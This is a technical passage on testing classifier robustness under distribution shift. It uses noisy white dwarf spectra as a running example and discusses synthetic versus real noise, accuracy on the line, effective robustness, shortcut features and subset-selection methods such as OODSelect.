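Correlation between errors can matter a good deal, even when the S/N at each wavelength is the same. Suppose a spectral line covers nine measurements with equal errors. If the errors are independent, the average of the measurements has an error one-third as large as a single measurement's. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the average has an error 0.58 times as large as a single measurement's, which is 1.7 times the error in the independent case. A classifier tested only with independent noise would seem better at finding lines in correlated noise than it is.

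Vincent, Bergeron and Dufour (2025) encountered this problem in *Synthetic Spectroscopy for White Dwarf Classification*. White dwarfs are the dense remnants of stars that have used up their fuel, and astronomers classify them by the elements that leave lines in their spectra. Some types are too rare to train on, so they computed spectra from models of the stars' atmospheres and added Gaussian noise that was equally strong at every wavelength, giving a median signal-to-noise ratio between 9 and 50. They trained six classifiers, five for particular chemical signatures and one for featureless spectra, which show no lines. Because noise can hide a faint line and make a spectrum look featureless, they labelled most spectra by their similarity to others with clear features instead of keeping each simulated star's label.

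They then tested the classifiers on real SDSS spectra in two bins, one with S/N above 20 and one with S/N between 10 and 20. They scored each class by F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases found. Against labels that astronomers had assigned by eye, the featureless class scored 80% in the higher bin and 26% in the lower. Ionised helium fell from 80% to 39% and calcium from 72% to 61%, but checks of individual spectra suggested that many of these disagreements were the astronomers' mistakes. With corrected labels, every class in the lower bin scored above 90% except the featureless one, which scored 35%.

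The classifiers' simulated training spectra already covered an S/N of 10 to 20. On simulated test spectra, the featureless classifier had found about 95% of the true cases with very few false alarms. Vincent and colleagues attribute its worse performance on real spectra at least partly to the noise, which in real weak spectra often varies with wavelength. Realistic noise matters most for the featureless class, because its training examples were mostly flat lines with noise added. Networks trained on real spectra recognised featureless stars with confidence, so real spectra contain enough information to identify them, and the simulated training data must be responsible for much of the failure.

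The fall to 35% makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Vincent and colleagues required a probability of 80% for most classes in the weaker bin, instead of 50%, and 401 spectra that astronomers had called featureless did not reach the threshold for any class. Counting unclassified spectra as featureless raises the score above 90%. The corrections in this bin are also based partly on the assumption that mistakes followed the same pattern as in the stronger bin.

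As further evidence of a mismatch, Vincent and colleagues report that real spectra became less probable under the simulated distribution as their S/N fell below 30. This evidence is weaker because noisy spectra are more spread out than clean ones, so each would be less probable even if the simulation were perfect. Comparing real and simulated spectra at the same S/N would show whether there is a mismatch.

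Binned real data contain all this structure without anyone having to describe it. They also preserve correlations between conditions, such as fog and dim light. This helps an observatory predict its accuracy on next year's weak spectra, but it doesn't help a researcher isolate the effect of noise. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that real datasets contain several natural shifts that can go unnoticed, and that large pretrained models that do well on controlled datasets are often less effective on real ones.

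### Whether synthetic results carry over

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared natural and synthetic shifts using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, which would include any binned test set. For each model they calculated effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy under a shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Effective robustness to image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-v2. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a particular model, the correlation was −0.05.

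This result made many researchers doubt synthetic tests, but it has two limits. The pictures in ImageNet-v2 are not especially noisy or blurred, so there was little reason to expect resistance to noise or blur to help. The models also hardly differed in effective robustness on ImageNet-v2. Among the more accurate ones, even the clearest exceptions gained only one or two points, and such a narrow range keeps correlations low. Another natural shift consists of small changes between neighbouring video frames. On that shift, models trained against adversarial attacks did have an average effective robustness of 5 to 7 points, though this training usually lowered their overall accuracy.

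Later results suggest that a synthetic test is more informative when it closely imitates the real condition. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that every tested method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examines models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing each model's score on artificially corrupted pictures with its score on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night.

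| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. But unlike Taori and colleagues, they do not adjust their correlations for accuracy on clean images. Models that are better overall tend to do better on both tests, which alone can produce a high correlation, so the low correlations are more informative than the high ones. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

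Methods that estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data, for example from the model's confidence, can also work on synthetic shifts but fail on real ones. An observatory might use such a method on its unlabelled weak spectra. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. A method counted as effective on a dataset if its scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the models' true accuracies. Nine of the ten were effective on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, but none were effective on wildlife photographs from cameras not used in training.

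On average, six methods were effective on the four corrupted datasets and about three on the other 25, but there were exceptions. Only four methods were effective on ImageNet-C at its highest severity, and two on a smaller version of it, while nine were effective on NICO++, a natural dataset in which the backgrounds change. Severity may explain some of the exceptions, because the one method that Yu and colleagues tested at all five levels worked less well as the corruption became stronger. They suggest that NICO++ is easy because its inputs change a lot while the relation between inputs and labels changes little. A method that works on spectra with added noise therefore needs to be checked on a labelled sample of real weak spectra.

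### Real noise on strong spectra

Researchers can combine the two approaches by adding noise from weak observations to strong ones. Kang and colleagues did this to test software that removes noise from stellar spectra. Because the SDSS observes each object several times, they could subtract the average of a star's exposures from each exposure and treat the remainder as noise. They took this noise from stars with an S/N between 10 and 20 and added it at random to spectra with an S/N above 60. The same method could test a classifier, because the objects and labels stay the same and the noise keeps its correlations and sky lines.

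With n equal exposures, the leftover noise has n − 1 times the variance of the noise in the combined spectrum. To imitate a combined spectrum, the experimenter should therefore divide the leftover noise by √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four exposures. Subtraction also removes any error that all the exposures share, such as a calibration fault, so the degraded spectra lack it.

If the classifier is less accurate on the weak bin than on strong spectra degraded in this way to the same range of S/N, noise that varies between exposures cannot explain the difference. The remaining possible causes are the objects, the class proportions, the labels and the shared errors. If the classifier is more accurate on the weak bin, the bin may contain easier classes, or its labels may come from software that makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

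### Repeated exposures of the same object

Instead of adding noise, one can observe the same objects under good and bad conditions. A single exposure out of four has about half the S/N of the combined spectrum, and the other three exposures can supply the label. The range is limited because going from an S/N of 40 to 10 would take sixteen exposures.

For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on or off and with different settings for sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. A later version, described in *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. One reason to use a real camera, given in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*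 (2025), is that earlier work with simulated camera sensors did not generalise well to real conditions. However, some of the photographs are so dark or bright that the object is no longer recognisable.

Wei and colleagues used these photographs to check whether synthetic and real degradation affect the same pictures. They applied nine corruptions at two severities to the originals and ran 44 classifiers on the results. For each classifier, they took the pictures it had classified correctly and ranked them by the average probability it gave the right class under corruption. The 20% of pictures with the lowest averages accounted for 67% of the failures in mild photographs of the screen and 45% of those in mild photographs of prints. When they ranked the pictures by confidence on the clean version instead, the lowest 20% accounted for 58% and 36%.

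The match was specific to each picture. When Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another from the same class, the area under the curve fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints. Under the most extreme print conditions, even the correct scores were no better than chance. A small or faint object is hard to make out under either kind of degradation, so the agreement under mild conditions does not show that both tests measure a failure to generalise.

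With all these versions, a researcher can trace the source of an accuracy drop. In this invented example, every row after the first has the same S/N distribution.

| Test spectra | Accuracy | What the fall from the row above reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong spectra | 92% | |
| The same spectra with Gaussian noise | 84% | The lower S/N |
| The same spectra with noise from real exposures | 80% | Structure in the noise |
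| Short exposures of the same objects | 79% | Errors shared by all exposures |
| Weak bin | 74% | Different objects, class proportions or labels |

Training a reference model on each kind of degraded spectrum would show how much of each of the first two falls comes from difficulty and how much from transfer. A small fall can still result from two larger effects that cancel, for instance if the weak bin has fainter lines but easier classes. The comparison between CNS-Bench and OOD-CV has no middle rows, so it cannot separate the effect of mild or unrealistic generated weather from that of other differences between the photographs.

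## Whether the test ranks models by robustness

Suppose two classifiers are trained only on strong spectra, and the first scores 74% on the weak bin while the second scores 80%. Both were tested on the same spectra, with the same noise and mix of objects, so the second one's lead can't be due to an easier test. Comparing models on one bin therefore seems to avoid most of the earlier objections, and many benchmarks rank models this way.

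But the second classifier may be better at classifying spectra overall. If it scored 96% on strong spectra and the first scored 92%, we would expect it to lead on weak ones too. To call it more robust, a researcher has to show that it does better on weak spectra than expected from its accuracy on strong ones. The fifth premise of the argument for "not robust" also requires that the result hold beyond this one split.

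### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured how closely accuracy after a shift follows accuracy before it. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts the points lay close to a rising line, the pattern known as accuracy on the line. The line is straightest when both accuracies are converted with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the function Φ used in the earlier examples:

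Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the test bin) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the training bins) + b

The fit can be very close, with an R² of 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet-v2 and 0.984 for 162 models on later satellite images. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it only along the line.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which such a line must appear. The label is +1 or −1, and the classifier adds up many weighted features, all with the same amount of noise. If a shift multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, every such classifier falls on a line with slope α/γ. (They also allow the signal to change in a random direction, which hardly matters when there are many features.) Doubling the noise gives a slope of 0.5. A classifier with 92% accuracy on strong spectra has a Φ⁻¹ of 1.41, which falls to 0.70, or 76% accuracy. The classifiers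 stay in the same order, so testing them on the weak bin adds no information about how they rank.

Ranking models by their accuracy drop is no better. On this line, a model with 60% accuracy drops 5 points to 55%, one with 92% drops 16 points to 76%, and one with 99.9% drops 6 points to 94%, even though noise affects all three in the same way.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues used to compare natural and synthetic shifts, subtracts the accuracy that the line predicts:

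effective robustness = accuracy on the test bin − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the training bins) + b)

The researcher estimates a and b from a set of ordinary models trained on the same bins. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the two classifiers from the beginning and a third compare as follows.

| Classifier | Strong spectra | Weak spectra | Predicted for weak spectra | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
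| First | 92% | 74% | 75.9% | −1.9 |
| Second | 96% | 80% | 80.9% | −0.9 |
| Third | 85% | 73% | 69.8% | +3.2 |

The second classifier's lead over the first shrinks from 6 points to 1. The third is the least accurate on weak spectra but has the highest effective robustness. The second is still the best choice for an observatory because it classifies the most spectra correctly. With 1,000 test spectra in each bin, the third classifier's effective robustness of 3.2 points is only about two standard errors from zero, so detecting small differences in effective robustness requires large test sets.

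Effective robustness also differs from the transfer gap, because it compares a model with others that are missing the same training data. If they all fail in the same way, the line already includes the failure. In the earlier two-feature example, a classifier with weights of 4 and 1 scored 98.7% on the clean bin and 73.2% on the noisy one. The best weights for the noisy bin would have scored 86.8% there. Suppose a second classifier uses the same two weights but also gives a useless third feature enough weight to double the variance of the noise in its sum on the clean bin. It scores 94.3% and 72.5%. A line through the two points slopes upward and gives both classifiers an effective robustness of zero, yet both fall far short of 86.8% on the noisy bin, mainly because they rely too much on the feature that got worse.

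Miller and colleagues found signs of such a shared loss in real models. They tested networks trained on ImageNet, without further training, on CIFAR-10 and a newer copy of it. These networks lost less accuracy on the newer photographs than the line for ordinary CIFAR-10 models predicts, but they still lost some. This suggests that the ordinary models' accuracy drops partly because they were trained on the original photographs and partly because the newer ones are harder for current methods.

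### Where the line breaks down

The line does not always hold. In the tumour data from *WILDS*, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one, and averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Pretraining can also move models to a different line, as it did for the wildlife photographs.

Noise can weaken the linear relationship, which matters for weak spectra. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. With noise that had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² was 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference, because the linear relationship depends on the shift scaling all variation in the data by the same factor.

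The two-feature example breaks that condition, since only the first feature gets noisier. Giving it more weight then raises accuracy on the clean bin and lowers it on the noisy one:

| Weights | Clean bin | Noisy bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| 1 and 1 | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| 4 and 1 | 98.7% | 73.2% |

Such reversals also occur in real data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found them in several datasets, most clearly among models trained to differ from one another. Testing only similar models can therefore make the linear pattern look more universal than it is. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to break the pattern.

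### Tests that cannot expose a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

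Researchers have developed many training methods to discourage shortcuts, but these have had little success on standard benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran nine methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully done, was as good as any of them. *Predictors from Causal Features Do Not Generalize Better to New Domains* (2024) reports a similar result for 16 tasks with tabular data. Models limited to features that influence the outcome did no better in new domains than models using all the features.

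Either shortcuts do little harm in practice, or these datasets do not penalise models for using them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the main requirement is that the shortcut's relation to the label reverses in the test data or that the shortcut's signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

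In a simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a regression using all features did better than one using only the causal feature as long as the other features kept their relation to the outcome, and did worse when that relation was reversed. The paper adds that this relation barely changed in the 16 tabular tasks, which would explain why limiting the features did not help there.

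Salaudeen and colleagues then audited leading datasets, including many from DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection) and *WILDS*. All but a few still showed accuracy on the line, which the researchers say makes a dataset misspecified for this purpose.

Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows what meeting the requirement involves. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that reads the digits perfectly scores 75%. Colour matches the label in about 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A model that uses colour alone therefore scores higher than the digit reader in training, at about 85%, but only 10% in the test. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes the Waterbirds test set, where land and water backgrounds are equally common for both kinds of bird, which makes the background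 shortcut useless instead of misleading. Both datasets are artificial. For real data, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that changed the usual relations between features and labels, such as a pandemic.

Their result implies that the line disappears if the conditions hold. A missing line is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the conditions hold, because wrong labels or noise that affects features unequally can also remove the line. A line is also less conclusive when the tested models resemble one another. The two classifiers with the useless third feature lie on a rising line even though the noisy bin penalises their reliance on the first feature. A third classifier with different weights would have revealed this.

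### When a weak bin exposes a shortcut

Suppose astronomers observed most of the galaxies in the training set with an instrument that leaves a faint ripple in its spectra, and most of the stars with another instrument. One classifier uses only a spectral line that distinguishes stars from galaxies. A second gives equal weight to the line and the ripple. In the strong bin, each feature has a signal of 1 and noise of 1.

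| Test condition | Line only | Line and ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bin | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Twice the noise in both features | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Twice the noise, ripple unrelated to the object | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| Twice the noise, ripple now typical of stars | 69.1% | 50.0% |

In the second row, the weak bin is much harder, but the classifier with the shortcut still scores higher. It would look like the better choice for weak spectra, and it would be the better choice as long as the observatory kept assigning the instruments the same way.

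The point at which the order changes is easy to calculate. If the ripple's signal is m, the second classifier does worse when:

(1 + m) / (√2 × noise) < 1 / noise

The noise cancels, leaving m < √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so increasing the noise in both features equally can never expose the shortcut in this example. To expose it, the ripple has to lose more than about 59% of its signal while the line keeps all of its own, or extra noise has to affect the ripple alone. If noise in the line stays at 1, noise in the ripple has to exceed √3, or about 1.73.

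Whether the ripple still indicates a galaxy in a real weak bin depends on why the spectra are weak. It does if they are short exposures from the same two instruments, but not if they come from a survey that used one instrument for everything. Before interpreting a ranking as evidence about shortcuts, a researcher should name the suspected shortcut and check how well it predicts the label in each bin. The instrument is usually on record, so a table of instruments against labels for each bin is enough.

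### Subsets on which better models do worse

A test set can contain some examples where relying on a shortcut hurts accuracy and others where it helps. Average accuracy over both may still rise with in-distribution accuracy across models. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding the examples where the shortcut hurts.

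They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same training data and record which test examples each gets right. OODSelect then looks for a subset of S examples on which accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy on familiar data. Trying every subset is impossible, so each example j gets a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, which the method adjusts step by step to minimise:

correlation(familiar accuracy, weighted test accuracy) + λ × (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

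The second term keeps the total weight close to S. For each dataset, the table gives the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, another demographic group | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
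| Everyday objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the X-ray subset covers more than half of its test set. The correlation was 0.85 on all the X-rays, but −0.99 on a selected 10,000, −0.83 on 50,000 and about zero on 60,000.

The share can make the reversal look larger than it is. Suppose better models do worse on 1,000 images, and a researcher adds 50,000 images that every model gets right. The ranking does not change, so the rank correlation stays the same, but differences in accuracy shrink to 1/51 of their former size. A large subset could therefore consist mostly of images that do not affect the ranking. To judge whether the reversal matters, readers need the slope of the relation, which measures how much accuracy the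 better models lose.

### Whether the selection creates the pattern

OODSelect chooses examples because they produce a negative correlation, so finding one proves nothing by itself. With enough examples, some will happen to be those that the better models got wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues made several checks:

- They chose the subsets using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20% and calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. A pattern due to chance errors of particular models should disappear on new ones.
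- They repeated the X-ray analysis with different families of networks for selection and testing. The correlation changed in strength, but the conclusion held.
- Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation in most cases, about 0.85 for large X-ray subsets. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than arbitrary choices would.
- Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, gave the same picture.
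- Choosing the examples furthest from the training data often gave positive correlations, so distance alone does not account for the pattern.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, at least for the larger subsets, but they don't show that shortcuts are the cause. Wrong labels would also produce a pattern that holds for new models. In a two-class task, a model that gives the true answer on 90% of mislabelled images scores 10% on them, and one that gives it on 80% scores 20%. The X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that learns the training sources' guidelines well may score worse where the new source's guidelines differ.

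To rule out general difficulty, including label noise, Salaudeen and colleagues looked at the examples that models misclassified most often and described the correlation there as near zero. For the X-rays, it was 0.00 in every subset of up to 1,000 images, as one would expect if nearly every model got all of them wrong, leaving no differences to correlate. The correlation was −0.44 on the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, so this check does not rule out labelling problems.

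However, models that match pictures with text, tested without training on these datasets, showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels were the whole explanation, the better of these models should have done worse too. The result fits better with the other models having learned something from the training data, perhaps a shortcut or an annotation guideline. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating the positive correlations as evidence of robustness, since both the familiar data and the subsets may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

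The selected X-rays differ from the rest in recognisable ways. In one selected subset, 68% had a label for less common conditions of the membrane around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full test set. This 7-point difference is a clue to the cause, but hardly a full explanation. In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues called accuracy on the line "often an artifact" of combining different examples. In the abstract of the published version, they wrote only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

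Researchers using a binned test should therefore compare the models' rankings within parts of the bin. An astronomer could compare them separately for each instrument, or for nearby and distant galaxies. Choosing these groups before looking at the results avoids the circularity of OODSelect and doesn't require training thousands of models.

### Why one attribute may not stand for another

A ranking that holds throughout one bin may still fail on a different attribute. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of shift in z, the features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift means that some values of z occur in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift means that values found in both go with different labels. With p for the training data and q for the test data:

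diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z found in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values found in both

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. In Colored MNIST, red and green occur in both datasets, so the diversity shift in colour is 0. If the two colours are equally common, each has a √(pq) of 0.5. Within each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.75, for example from 85% to 10%. The changes for the two labels add up to 1.5, so the correlation shift is ½ × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

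A held-out S/N bin is at the other extreme. No S/N value occurs in both datasets, so for S/N alone the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. A good result there is evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar noise, but not that it can handle a familiar ripple that starts to indicate stars instead of galaxies, unless what the ripple indicates also changes in that bin.

For real images, nobody knows in advance which features make up z, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell from an image and its label which dataset the image came from. They used the features it learned to estimate both quantities. Wildlife photographs from new cameras and tissue from new hospitals showed mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST showed mainly correlation shift, as did a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is linked to gender. ImageNet-v2 had noticeable correlation shift, although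 its pictures look much like those in the original ImageNet.

The framework assumes that the features that determine the label remain visible in both datasets, so some model could do equally well on each. A weak bin breaks this assumption when noise hides the spectral line. The two quantities therefore describe the kind of shift but do not replace a reference model.

Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 specialised methods and found that most of those methods beat it on at most one of the two kinds of dataset. They tuned the methods on the test data for Colored MNIST and the portraits, which may have inflated some of the scores. But a method that does not beat ordinary training even when tuned on the test data is unlikely to beat it without that tuning.

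Results also don't always carry over between datasets with the same kind of shift. Group DRO, whose advantage in Madras and Zemel's study depended on how they selected the test pictures, scored 95.2% on tissue from a new hospital, slightly above the 94.7% of ordinary training. On wildlife photographs from new locations, it scored 36.8%, while ordinary training scored 42.6%.
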